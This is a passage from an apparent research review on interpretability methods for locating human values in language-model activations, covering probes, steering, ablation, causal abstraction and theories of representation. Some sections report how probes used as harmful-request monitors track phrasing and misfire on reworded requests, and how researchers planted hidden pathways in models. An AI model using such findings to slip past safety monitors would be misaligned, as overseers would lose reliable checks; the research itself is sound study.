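In ELMo, ordinary subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between layers was only a loss of information about which word was present. In RoBERTa, a transformer, part-of-speech information that the input layer lacked remained available in much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern across layers.

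The method suits values because they depend heavily on context. "He followed her home" may describe a threat or a kindness on an icy night, and the individual words don't show which. If adding a middle layer to a probe that already has the input layer improves its prediction of care, the model has combined the words into something more informative about care. The improvement could still come from information about tone, which also depends on context.

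### A probe that reads tone

Suppose that 90 of 100 caring texts are warm in tone, and 90 of 100 uncaring texts are cold. A caring text with a cold tone might be a night nurse's notes ("Temperature at two and at four. Changed the sheets."). An uncaring text with a warm tone might describe a man who thinks fondly of his dear old neighbour while stepping over him. One probe detects care itself. Another detects only tone, so it classifies every warm text as caring and every cold text as uncaring.

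| Texts | Warm, caring | Cold, caring | Warm, uncaring | Cold, uncaring | Tone probe | Care probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 100% |
| Crossed evenly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| Pairing reversed | 10 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 100% |

On the texts as collected, the tone probe gets 180 of 200 right, and it would do about as well on held-out texts from the same collection. Only texts in which tone and care don't match can show that it reads tone instead of care. The reversed collection gives the clearest evidence. A score of 50% might just mean that the probe works poorly on unfamiliar texts, but 10% is far too low for guessing, so the probe must be reading something that now predicts the wrong answer. Real probes may well read a little of both tone and care and score somewhere in between.

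Conditional probing can help even with the lopsided collection, if someone has labelled the texts for tone. Before seeing a text, the uncertainty about care is 1 bit. Knowing the tone lowers it to

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

With tone as the baseline, an activation that encodes only tone adds no information, while one that fully represents care adds the remaining 0.47 bits. That result would depend heavily on the 20 exceptional texts, so it is usually better to write more of them.

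These controls work only for correlates that somebody has thought of. For example, a researcher may balance tone but still set every caring text in a hospital. As a more systematic check, *Probing the Probes* (2025) suggests deliberately training a second probe to detect features that accompany the concept but aren't necessary to it, then comparing the two probes. In that paper, ordinary probes often reached high accuracy while relying heavily on such features.

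### Examples that differ only in the value

Researchers often have a language model write the example texts, which brings in correlates that nobody chose. *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* reports a case in which GPT-4o was simply asked for texts that did and did not express "security", one of the ten Schwartz values. The texts expressing it often used words like "online", "digital" and "financial", while the others often used "social", "individual" and "policies". Of the 25 most frequent context words in each set, 22 were missing from the other set's list. A probe trained on these texts would find a direction for digital and financial topics as much as for the value of security.

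The researchers therefore built matched pairs of texts. They first used several prompts to get texts that expressed the value with varied pronouns, sentence structures, situations, actions and dialogue. Then they gave each text back to GPT-4o and asked for a counterpart in which the characters act on the opposite value and everything else changes as little as possible. "Financial" and "family" now appeared on both sides, and only 8 of the 25 words appeared on just one side. Three people checked 200 of the texts, 20 for each value, and judged 98%, 99% and 95% of them suitable. Directions from the matched texts also controlled the model's answers better than directions from the unmatched ones.

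Matching can't remove every confound. The unshared words included "safe", "secure" and "peace" on one side and "freely" and "unpredictability" on the other, so a classifier that only looked for these words could still sort many of the texts. The digital sense of security may also have survived. When the researchers translated the matched direction back into vocabulary in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ten closest tokens included "diligence" and "awareness", but also "Installing" and "installing". Some of the other lists contained fragments of computer code, so these last two tokens may be noise.

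In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) varied moral value independently of other kinds of goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, and made four versions of each, with zero to about four grammatical mistakes. One version of a kidney donation began "I donating me kidney". Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated across the 68 sentences (0.05). They then derived a moral direction from 48 good and 48 bad acts, and a grammatical direction from correct and incorrect sentences.

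The moral direction had passed its checks, since projections onto it correlated with people's ratings of 464 other moral scenarios but not with unrelated qualities such as the size of animals. Yet across the crossed sentences, the moral and grammatical projections were correlated in almost every model tested. Agreement with human ratings on one set of texts therefore did not guarantee that the moral and grammatical directions could be told apart on another. The models' answers also mixed up morality and grammar. Qwen2.5 7B rated a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop −3.77 for grammar, on a scale from −10 to 10, though its moral ratings hardly varied with grammar.

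Emotion should be controlled for in the same way, and Reblitz-Richardson's matched non-moral concepts did not do this. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that added a narrator's feelings, such as pride or fear, to moral situations without changing the act. Positive feelings made models rate the act as more acceptable and negative feelings less, which reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements. The experiment measured answers, not activations, but it would be surprising if emotion did not also affect a moral probe. A researcher could test this by writing every act in both a calm and an emotional version.

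### Probes on other people's texts

Testing a probe on a dataset that somebody else built takes less imagination than crossing texts by hand, because the new texts will probably have different correlates. Most such tests so far concern safety, and many of the results are poor.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in seven models. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets, but the probes caught only between 0% and 43% of the requests in two new collections of harmful requests. These low figures probably understate how well the probes distinguish the two kinds of request, because the new collections contained no harmless requests. A probe whose threshold for labelling a request harmful is too high would catch almost none of the requests in such a collection, even if it still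 gave harmful requests higher scores than harmless ones.

The result of Wang and colleagues' next experiment is harder to dismiss. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something innocent but otherwise keep the wording, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased some of the innocent requests, the probes correctly classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless. The probes had learned how the people who compile harmful requests tend to phrase them. This should have been suspected earlier, because a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases had done nearly as well as the probes on the original data, with accuracies from 84% to 100%.

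Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where keywords are much less useful because safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, as in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos measured success by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe request scores higher than a random safe one. On kinds of request left out of the training, probes on four base models reached 0.88 to 0.93 and the best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes evidently relied on more than the alarming words.

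On requests from a different benchmark, the probes' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic requests and at most 3% of ordinary ones, but also 29% to 42% of requests that sound harmful and aren't. A cut-off set to catch 90% of the unsafe requests in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the new toxic ones. Changing the model affected the probes much less than changing the requests. When Tsatsos applied the same probes, without retraining them, to models that developers had trained further from the same base models, the AUC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03.

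In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a moral question asks about an act in terms of a rule or its outcomes. The probe classified every benchmark question correctly, but those questions followed fixed templates. On 32 questions that Shi phrased in new ways, it got 19 right (59%), while a classifier based on word counts got 16 and a hand-made list of keywords got 24. Shi concludes that the probe generalises somewhat beyond the wording of its templates. The evidence for this is thin, because random guessing would get 19 or more right about 19% of the time.

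Shi also left out each of four sources in turn when training the probe, then tested it on the one left out. The probe scored between 90% and 100% on three of them and 52%, about chance, on the fourth, a set of questions about duties and excuses. In that set, unlike the others, the questions about rules and those about outcomes opened with the same words.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a moral probe that did better. Reblitz-Richardson first trained probes on OLMo-2 1B with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes reached 96% accuracy, but a word-count classifier reached 86%. A harder set had 200 pairs in which the act stays the same and a milder word changes its moral character. For example, someone lies to her parents to protect her brother or to humiliate him, or a man gives his last loaf to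 a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. Other pairs varied an act's consequence or the roles of the people involved, as when a judge accepts a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner.

Reblitz-Richardson trained on three kinds of pair and tested on the fourth. The probe averaged 85%, against 60% for a classifier based on word counts. That gap slightly overstates the probe's success, because a word-count classifier can't connect "innocent" with "safe", while any language model's input layer places related words near each other. A probe might therefore succeed just by detecting whether the changed word is pleasant. In the loaf of bread pair, however, the sadder word belongs to the kinder act. If the other pairs of that kind are similar, a probe that detected only pleasantness would have scored below 50% on them, as the tone probe did on the reversed texts. The probe scored at least 80%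 on every kind of pair. This is the best evidence so far that a moral probe can detect more than keywords and pleasantness, though it comes from short sentences by a single author.

### What a well-controlled probe establishes

Suppose a probe for care passes all these tests: it is a single weighted sum, beats a baseline that uses only individual words, still works when tone, topic and emotion are varied independently of care, and works on texts that other people wrote. The activations then contain information, in a simple form, about care or about a correlate that the tests missed. This is more than Pimentel and colleagues' argument guarantees for any text and any network, because we have no reason to expect a random network to contain a simple direction that passes all these tests.

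A linear probe's simplicity matters because each layer of a transformer starts by computing weighted sums of the residual stream, much as the probe does, so later layers could easily extract the same information. But the probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used that information. Tsatsos ran no causal test and measured no behaviour, so even the probes' success on XSTest doesn't show whether those models ever use it. Testing that requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

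## Does the model use what the probe finds?

Researchers have three main ways to change an activation while a model runs, and each tests something slightly different. They can push the activation along a direction, remove its component in that direction, or replace it with an activation recorded while the model processed another text.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. If $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to a length of 1 and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, then

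$$h' = h + \alpha\hat v$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from the concept. *Ablation* subtracts whatever the activation has along the direction, so that every text gets a score of zero:

$$h' = h - (\hat v\cdot h)\,\hat v$$

*Swapping*, also known as activation patching or an interchange intervention, uses two texts. The researcher runs the model on a source text and saves its activation $h_s$, then runs it on a target text and puts $h_s$ in place of the target's own activation $h_t$. To copy only the part along one direction, the formula is

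$$h' = h_t + (\hat v\cdot h_s - \hat v\cdot h_t)\,\hat v$$

In the invented two-number model with the care direction (0.6, 0.8), the operations work out like this:

| Operation | Sentence | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with α = 5 | She sat up all night with her tax return. | (1, 1) becomes (4, 5) | 1.4 becomes 6.4 |
| Ablation | He carried the old man's bags upstairs. | (4, 5) becomes (0.16, −0.12) | 6.4 becomes 0 |
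| Swapping in the score of "He carried his own bags upstairs." | He carried the old man's bags upstairs. | (4, 5) becomes (1.84, 2.12) | 6.4 becomes 2.8 |

Steering gave the sentence about the tax return exactly the same activation as the one about the old man's bags, so the later layers of this tiny model receive the same input for both. Ablation set the score to 0, though none of the eight original sentences scored below 1.4. Because zero can be a score that no real text produces, researchers often set the score to its average instead. A swap always uses a score that some real text produced.

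Steering tests whether a push along a direction is *sufficient* to change the output. Ablation tests whether the direction is *necessary* for the model's output. Swapping can test sufficiency, by copying a caring score into a neutral text, or necessity, by copying a neutral score into a caring text.

A direction can pass one test and fail the other. A push along a direction may change the output through a route that the model never takes by itself, so a successful push doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. Ablation can leave the output unchanged even when the model does use the direction, because the model may hold the same information in several places. When ablation does change the output, the researcher still has to remove some other directions for comparison, because any damage might have had that effect. Reblitz-Richardson's ablations of moral directions in OLMo had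 no such control.

### Causal abstraction

"The output will change" is a weak prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a much stricter one. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what the network computes, as a small set of variables that determine one another, and states which parts of the network correspond to which variables. The hypothesis is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions have the same results in both:

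$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the hypothesis, $i$ is an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the hypothesis. Run computes the values of all the variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's numbers into the terms of the hypothesis.

Their example is a small network with four inputs, each 0 or 1. According to the hypothesis, one variable records whether the first two inputs match, another records whether the last two match, and the output is "yes" if these two variables agree. For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so the output is "yes". Suppose the researcher replaces the network's state for the first pair with the state from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, where the first pair doesn't match. The hypothesis predicts that the output will become "no", although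 the network still receives the original inputs. The hypothesis makes a prediction like this for every combination of runs, and each could turn out wrong.

A hypothesis about moral judgement could be tested the same way. Suppose a model calls an act wrong if it hurts someone who hasn't agreed to it. Copying the state for agreement from a story about a boxing match into one about a street assault should change the model's judgement from "wrong" to "acceptable". Copying the state for lack of agreement from the assault into a story about a man watering his garden should change nothing, because nobody gets hurt. If the copied state merely represented disapproval, the model might call the watering wrong.

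The hypothesis is meaningful only if there are limits on how the researcher maps it onto the network. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough mapping can align any network with any algorithm. One way to limit the mapping is to treat each variable as a single direction. The main experiments on values test the prediction that a bigger push towards a value will produce more answers that express it, which is looser than what causal abstraction requires.

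### Steering answers to a moral questionnaire

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* tests the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, 14 in all, which is more than any other study discussed here. The researchers started with vignettes that psychologists had written to illustrate violations of a single moral foundation, such as a woman commenting out loud on how fat another woman looks in her jeans. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, until each of the five foundations had over 200. The researchers then took the difference of means between each foundation's vignettes and a similar number about breaches of mere convention. The convention vignettes make a better contrast than neutral sentences would, because both sets describe people doing what they shouldn't, and some of the general disapproval ought to cancel out.

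They checked the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. For every foundation, they projected the labelled posts and a set of non-moral posts onto the direction and measured the gap between the two sets of scores:

$$\widetilde W_1 = \frac{W_1(A,B)}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}$$

$W_1$ is the average distance the scores in $A$ would have to move to match the distribution of those in $B$, and $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$ is the typical spread within each set. A value of 0.5 therefore means the sets are about half a standard deviation apart. The separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 across combinations of the seven base models and the foundations.

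These figures are for the best layer in each case, so they are somewhat higher than a typical layer would give. In the median base model, the AUC was 0.61 for authority and 0.56 for loyalty, which means that a random post about loyalty outscored a random non-moral post only 56% of the time. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral posts scored lower than non-moral posts in a third of the layers, averaged over the foundations. Post-training reduced that share to 4%. The vignette directions evidently carry over to ordinary people's writing, but only weakly.

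In the steering experiment, the models answered a psychological questionnaire about moral foundations by rating items from 1 to 5. The researchers added a foundation's direction at the last token of the prompt and calculated the average rating from the model's probabilities for the five digits. They tried six strengths, from −20% to +20% of the typical length of an activation at that layer. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose roughly linearly with steering strength, and a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation. In the 11 models also tested on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, steering never lowered accuracy by more than 2.25 percentage points.

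The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers steered at every layer and counted a combination if even one layer gave a rising, nearly straight line. Small changes to the input of a smooth function usually produce proportional changes in its output, whatever their direction. At any one layer, half of all random directions would raise the score, so with dozens of layers, many random directions might also have passed. The appendices compare autoencoder features with a random direction, but they report no steering along random directions, so it's impossible to tell how many would have passed.

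Some of the effects that passed were also tiny. In the base version of Mistral-7B, the slope was 0.13, so the strongest push raised the rating by about 0.03 points on the five-point scale. The effect was much larger in the instruction-tuned version, where the slope was 2.62 and the same push raised the rating by about half a point.

The researchers also steered four of the models along combinations of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each direction. These combinations had a larger effect than the original directions in 17 of 20 cases. The results aren't independent confirmation, since the researchers chose the features for their similarity to those directions. The larger effect also sometimes came with a larger loss of accuracy. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest steering along the combinations lowered MMLU accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with at most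 0.6 for the original direction.

For the main experiment, the researchers report only the score of the foundation they were steering towards. Steering that simply made the model give higher ratings would have raised the scores for loyalty and sanctity along with care. A further experiment avoids this problem. The researchers steered along a direction running from authority to care while the models filled in a questionnaire about the Schwartz values. In theory, this should raise universalism and benevolence and lower tradition and conformity. The researchers subtracted each model's average rating before scoring, so a general tendency to give high ratings couldn't have produced that pattern.

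The changes went the predicted way in 64 of 84 cases, or 76%, where chance would give about half. The cases overlap, because two of the six measures combine several values and partly repeat the other four. The results also varied widely between models. Only four of the 14 models shifted as predicted on the question about political views, and those four also moved as predicted on every other measure. The base Mistral moved the wrong way on all six. These results are still better evidence than the 68 out of 70, because the theory could have failed in either direction.

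Both experiments measure the digit a model would give to a general statement. A model that rates compassion a 5 instead of a 4 may still give a user the same advice about a sick neighbour.

### Comparison with random directions

The usual control for steering is to push equally hard in directions that mean nothing. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), a study of pleasant and unpleasant states, uses random directions at right angles to each other, each scaled to push as hard as the direction being tested.

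Shi made a small comparison of this kind with the probe for a moral question's framing, meaning whether it appeals to a rule or to outcomes. A second probe detected whether the correct judgement was "acceptable". The two probes' directions were nearly independent. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores on the framing direction had a correlation of 0.90 with the question's framing and 0.03 with the correct answer. Shi then steered the model along the framing direction and measured the change in the log-odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". The average absolute change was 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions.

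Steering along the framing direction clearly changed the answers more than steering along the two random directions, but random steering of the same strength still produced about 40% as much change. That is a good reason to distrust steering results that lack this comparison. Two random directions are also too few to show how much the effect of random steering varies. A hundred would allow an estimate of how often a random direction would match the framing direction. More reassuringly, steering changed the answers about as much as rewriting the question from one framing to the other did.

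The direction of the effect is less clear. For questions that appeal to a rule and have "acceptable" as the correct answer, one set of Shi's results shows a shift of 2.03 towards "acceptable". Another shows a shift of 1.08 away from it, apparently for the same push at the same layer.

Shi also wrote ten pairs of questions in which the rule and the outcomes point to opposite answers. In one, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine and must choose between a child and an old man who was ahead in the queue. Steering changed three of the ten answers to the rule-framed questions, all from wrong to right, and none to the outcome-framed ones. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers of both kinds. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five, and Shi notes that the model may have been too confident about the outcome-framed questions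 for any push to change its answers.

Removing the directions had almost no selective effect on the model's judgements. Shi therefore claims only that pushing along the framing direction is enough to shift answers, and suggests that other parts of the model hold the same information. This is possible, but the result would be the same if the model normally made little use of the direction. Another of Shi's findings points towards this second explanation. On prompts that favoured neither framing, the activation's score on the framing direction had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the style of reasoning the model then used.

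### Definitions, events and decisions

A direction might affect how a model talks about a value without affecting how it recognises the value in a story or chooses between actions. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested these three abilities separately in six models with 3 to 9 billion weights. They used ten values, some moral (such as equality and integrity) and some not (such as curiosity and rest). To find the directions, they collected short explanations of sentences about each value and of unrelated sentences. GPT-4o scored every word from 0 to 6 for its relevance to the value, and they trained a probe to predict the scores from the activations.

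The probes were trained only on abstract discussion, yet they also gave high scores to stories that illustrated the matching value and to the models' own comments on those stories. Zhang and colleagues then steered the models along the probe directions during three tasks: judging whether an abstract description was related to the value, judging whether a story was, and choosing between two actions in an everyday dilemma.

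Steering towards a value made models clearly more likely to find it in a story and, in a dilemma, to choose the action that expressed it. Steering away had the opposite effect. In one dilemma, a student's friend comes from a country on bad terms with the student's own and wants to talk over dinner about the conflict. Without steering, Llama-3-8B chose to discuss it openly. When steered towards patriotism, it chose to move the conversation to common interests and the good points of the student's country. The question was only "What would you do?", with no mention of patriotism, so steering affected the model's choice and not just its use of a word.

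For abstract descriptions, the average answer stayed near 50% whatever the push. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract value concepts are "stable anchors" that resist interference. But they also point out that the models' answers about these texts were already close to a firm yes or no, and this may be the whole explanation. If a push adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes", a probability of 50% rises to 73%, while one of 99% rises only to 99.6%. Zhang and colleagues had removed the clear-cut cases from the stories and dilemmas but not from the descriptions, so the comparison wasn't fair. Measuring the change in log-odds, or using descriptions that leave the model undecided, would show whether answers about abstract descriptions are harder to shift.

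The instructions for writing the dilemmas put the action that expresses the value first, under the label A. Unless someone shuffled the options later, an intervention that made the model favour the letter A would have looked like a change in its values.

### Activations that no text produces

A strong push may change the output only because it moves the activation to a value no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. This can be harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It matters when the unusual activation triggers a process the model doesn't normally use, so that the expected answer appears for the wrong reason.

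In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on pathways that are normally inactive. Liu and Chen planted such pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion weights, and tested the models on simple tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" after a sentence about a king. The planted pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, but could become active when an intervention pushed the model's state past its natural limits. Liu and Chen could switch these pathways off to see exactly which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them.

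Liu and Chen found that checking how far the changed activation lies from natural ones did not reliably detect false successes. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation identified them with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. If anything, interventions that worked through a planted pathway produced activations closer to natural ones than interventions that worked properly.

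This weakens a check that Shi carried out. With the strongest push, 94.2% of the 3,584 numbers in the activation stayed within three standard deviations of their usual average, compared with about 99.7% for normally distributed numbers. Roughly 200 numbers therefore had unusual values. Even if every number were in its usual range, the combination might never occur naturally.

Liu and Chen used a better control. They forced each unit in the later layers to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. This identified false successes well, with an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00, when the hidden pathway made individual units unusually active. When each unit stayed within its own range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. More elaborate versions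 did better in some cases, but nobody has a reliable test for these pathways yet.

Researchers disagree about how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their normal range. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was more worrying. Liu and Chen ran an automated search for directions that changed the model's choice between "is" and "are", excluding the directions that actually carried the information. The search still found some that worked, and about 30% of those successes depended on unusual activity in later layers.

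The danger seems greatest when a researcher optimises a direction to change the output, because the search will use any route that works. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of these searches' successes came mainly through them. Differences of means and probe weights are less exposed to this problem because they come from the texts alone. Abootorabi and colleagues found something similar for values: methods that optimise for behaviour steered models about as well as methods based on how activations are distributed, but the behaviour-optimised directions showed little of the structure that Schwartz's theory predicts. A direction can therefore change a model's answers effectively without being how the model itself represents the value.

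### Positive feeling and agreement

Even a push that stays within the normal range might work by making the model more positive in general. Kind acts are pleasant to read about, and a more positive model might rate compassion more highly along with everything else. Positivity is easy to steer. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) subtracted a direction derived from good news while three small models processed neutral prompts, and between 70% and 84% of the prompts shifted towards negative feeling.

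The vignettes in *Tracing Moral Foundations* may have this confound. The paper used a program to score their sentiment and found that the moral vignettes were not uniformly more negative than those about convention, so the five directions are unlikely to all be a single direction for bad feeling. But the loyalty vignettes were more positive than the convention vignettes, and the authority vignettes were more negative, so the loyalty and authority directions could each still partly encode sentiment.

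To rule out that a steering effect comes from general positivity, a researcher can also steer with a direction that is just as positive but unrelated to the value. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) made this comparison in *Echoes of Deeds*. They gave models a short history of a person's past behaviour and then an unrelated decision, such as how much of an accidental €30 credit to return. The histories came from a collection of everyday acts that people had labelled morally good, neutral or bad. They computed a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for neutral histories from the average for good ones. They computed the comparison direction in a similar way, using histories that were favourable but not moral.

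When La Cava and Tagarelli steered models that had read a neutral history, the moral direction made the honest choice more or less likely, depending on the sign of the push. Its effect was stronger than that of the favourable non-moral direction. They chose the layer partly because the two directions differed there, but they measured the effect on decisions they had not used to choose it. General positivity is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation, provided the histories of good deeds came across as no more positive than the favourable non-moral ones. Otherwise, it could explain some of the difference.

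La Cava and Tagarelli also rotated the labels on the three options so that a bias toward one letter couldn't be mistaken for honesty. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution with yes-or-no questions in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They studied personas such as a narcissist by having the model accept or reject statements. The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so a model that just said "yes" more often would not have scored better.

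### Priming words

A push towards courage might only make the model more sensitive to the word "courage", much as mentioning it in the prompt would. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples looks very like this. In the story, a scientist persists with a theory that her peers ridicule, sustained "not by courage" but by a towering ego. Qwen3-8B said no when asked whether the text was related to courage. After a push it said yes, and explained that the text contrasts courage with ego. The new answer isn't exactly wrong, but the model had become more sensitive to the word, not to any brave act.

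Bigelow and colleagues offer a more general account of the likeness between steering and prompting. They treat the model as weighing a concept $c$ (say, that it is speaking as a narcissist) against the alternative $c'$, given a prompt $x$:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The first term on the right is how likely the concept was before the prompt, and the second is the evidence from the prompt. According to Bigelow and colleagues' theory, steering changes the first term and examples in the prompt change the second. Because the two terms are added together, steering can have the same effect as adding a number of examples. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 examples of a persona's answers while steering it at different strengths. For strengths the theory hadn't been fitted to, its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the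 model's actual probabilities.

If this account is right, steering a model towards benevolence may be much like showing it a page of benevolent answers and letting it continue in character. The direction still affects the output, but it could do so through a persona, a topic or a set of words as easily as through any assessment of what would help someone.

To guard against priming by words, researchers should measure something that doesn't involve the value's vocabulary, such as the sum of money returned in La Cava and Tagarelli's example or the choice over dinner in Zhang and colleagues' dilemma. They should also build a comparison direction from texts that mention the value without displaying it, like the story of the scientist, and steer with that. If a direction built from mere mentions of courage changes the model's decisions as much as the supposed direction for courage does, the model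 is probably responding only to the word.

Some directions would pass all these tests. Pushing the model along them would beat random pushes, leave the later layers in their ordinary state, and change decisions in ways that neither mood nor wording could explain. Researchers could then conclude that such a direction influences what the model writes, but not yet that it connects the model to anyone's values. Every one of these experiments starts with a finished model and ends with its output. The people whose values are in question appear only as the writers and labellers of the texts, and what they care about does not change between runs.

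## What makes an internal state about human values rather than a correlate?

Suppose a certain brain state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow through the window at night. Most people would say the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. But if a state represents whatever it carries information about, this one represents "a horse, or a cow at night", and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. It was a problem for theories that explained representation through physical correlation, which *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* associates with Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor. In the dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen argue that most interpretability research has the same problem, because it looks for whatever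 an activation correlates with.

A direction that affects a model's decisions about care might represent what is good for the person in the text, what people approve of, what annotators mark as good, or what sounds kind. All four are present when a daughter sits with her father in hospital. When a swindler tells a widow to let him worry about the money, only the kind sound remains, yet the direction's score may still be high. In that case, the direction either misrepresents what is good for the widow or correctly represents how the swindler sounds. The label "care" doesn't settle which, because the researcher chose it. Petersen wants an account on which a state can be wrong "by its own lights", whatever an observer expected of it.

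Sometimes the mistake is the researcher's rather than the model's. As a commenter on the dialogue points out, if an autoencoder feature for cats also responds to raccoons, the fault may lie in how the autoencoder learned the feature, while the model itself detects cats well. The invented two-number model, for example, represented care and warm wording separately, but the researcher's direction mixed the two and so responded to a golden evening as if it were a kindness.

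### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that activations represent a property of a text if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and they can misrepresent the property. She turns each criterion into a test that uses probes.

A successful probe is enough to show information. Use is harder to test, because nobody knows how the model's later layers read the information, and any one probe may read it differently. Harding therefore takes a whole set of accurate probes, each simple enough to be a plausible stand-in for the later layers. Her *ablate* intervention, $a$, has to make every probe $g$ in the set less certain about the activation $h$:

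$$H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))$$

$H$ is the uncertainty of the probe's answer, which is highest when the probe gives "caring" a probability of 50%. The intervention must also barely change the outputs of the probes for all other properties. Harding calls this the *control* condition. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

Harding illustrates the control condition with the sentence "The man with the children waves at us". Suppose a researcher erases the information about which nouns are singular, and the model can no longer choose between "waves" and "wave". The model may have used that information, but the intervention may also have scrambled the model's representation of the sentence's grammar, so that it no longer connects the verb with "man".

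To test for misrepresentation, Harding uses a *correct* intervention, which moves the probes' answers closer to the true label $p$, again leaving other properties alone:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,g(a(h))) < D_{KL}(p\,\|\,g(h))$$

When exactly one label is true, the distance $D_{KL}$ is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives that label. If changing the activation to represent the true label improves the model's output, the original activation misrepresented the property. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing the activation to represent a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. A *modify* intervention changes the activation to represent any label the researcher chooses, true or not.

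Suppose a text describes a man who thinks fondly of his dear old neighbour while stepping over him. If the probes give "caring" a probability of 90%, they are 3.3 bits from the true label, "uncaring". An intervention that lowers this probability to 20% brings them within 0.3 bits. It must leave other probes' readings of the warm tone unchanged, which is impossible if the activation contains only tone. The test can therefore distinguish care from tone, provided that the probes have already classified care correctly in texts where the two differ.

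The correct intervention requires a true label, though, and "improves" requires a measure of success. A grammarian can supply both for "waltzes", but for values both depend on which external standard is chosen. A researcher who corrects activations towards annotators' labels and measures success by annotators' ratings will find the cases where the model was wrong about the annotators' judgments. Harding doesn't claim to resolve this. She describes her criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, and notes that it is unclear which task should count because models are trained in several stages.

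### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts most of this but does not require that the state be able to misrepresent. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances.

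Harding's reason for including misrepresentation was that correct representations explain a system's successes and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman replies that an accurate representation can lead to failure and an inaccurate one to success, using maps of Toronto as examples. Someone who lines up an accurate map with the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will arrive safely with a map that gets every other street wrong. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, yet by definition nobody can know something false.

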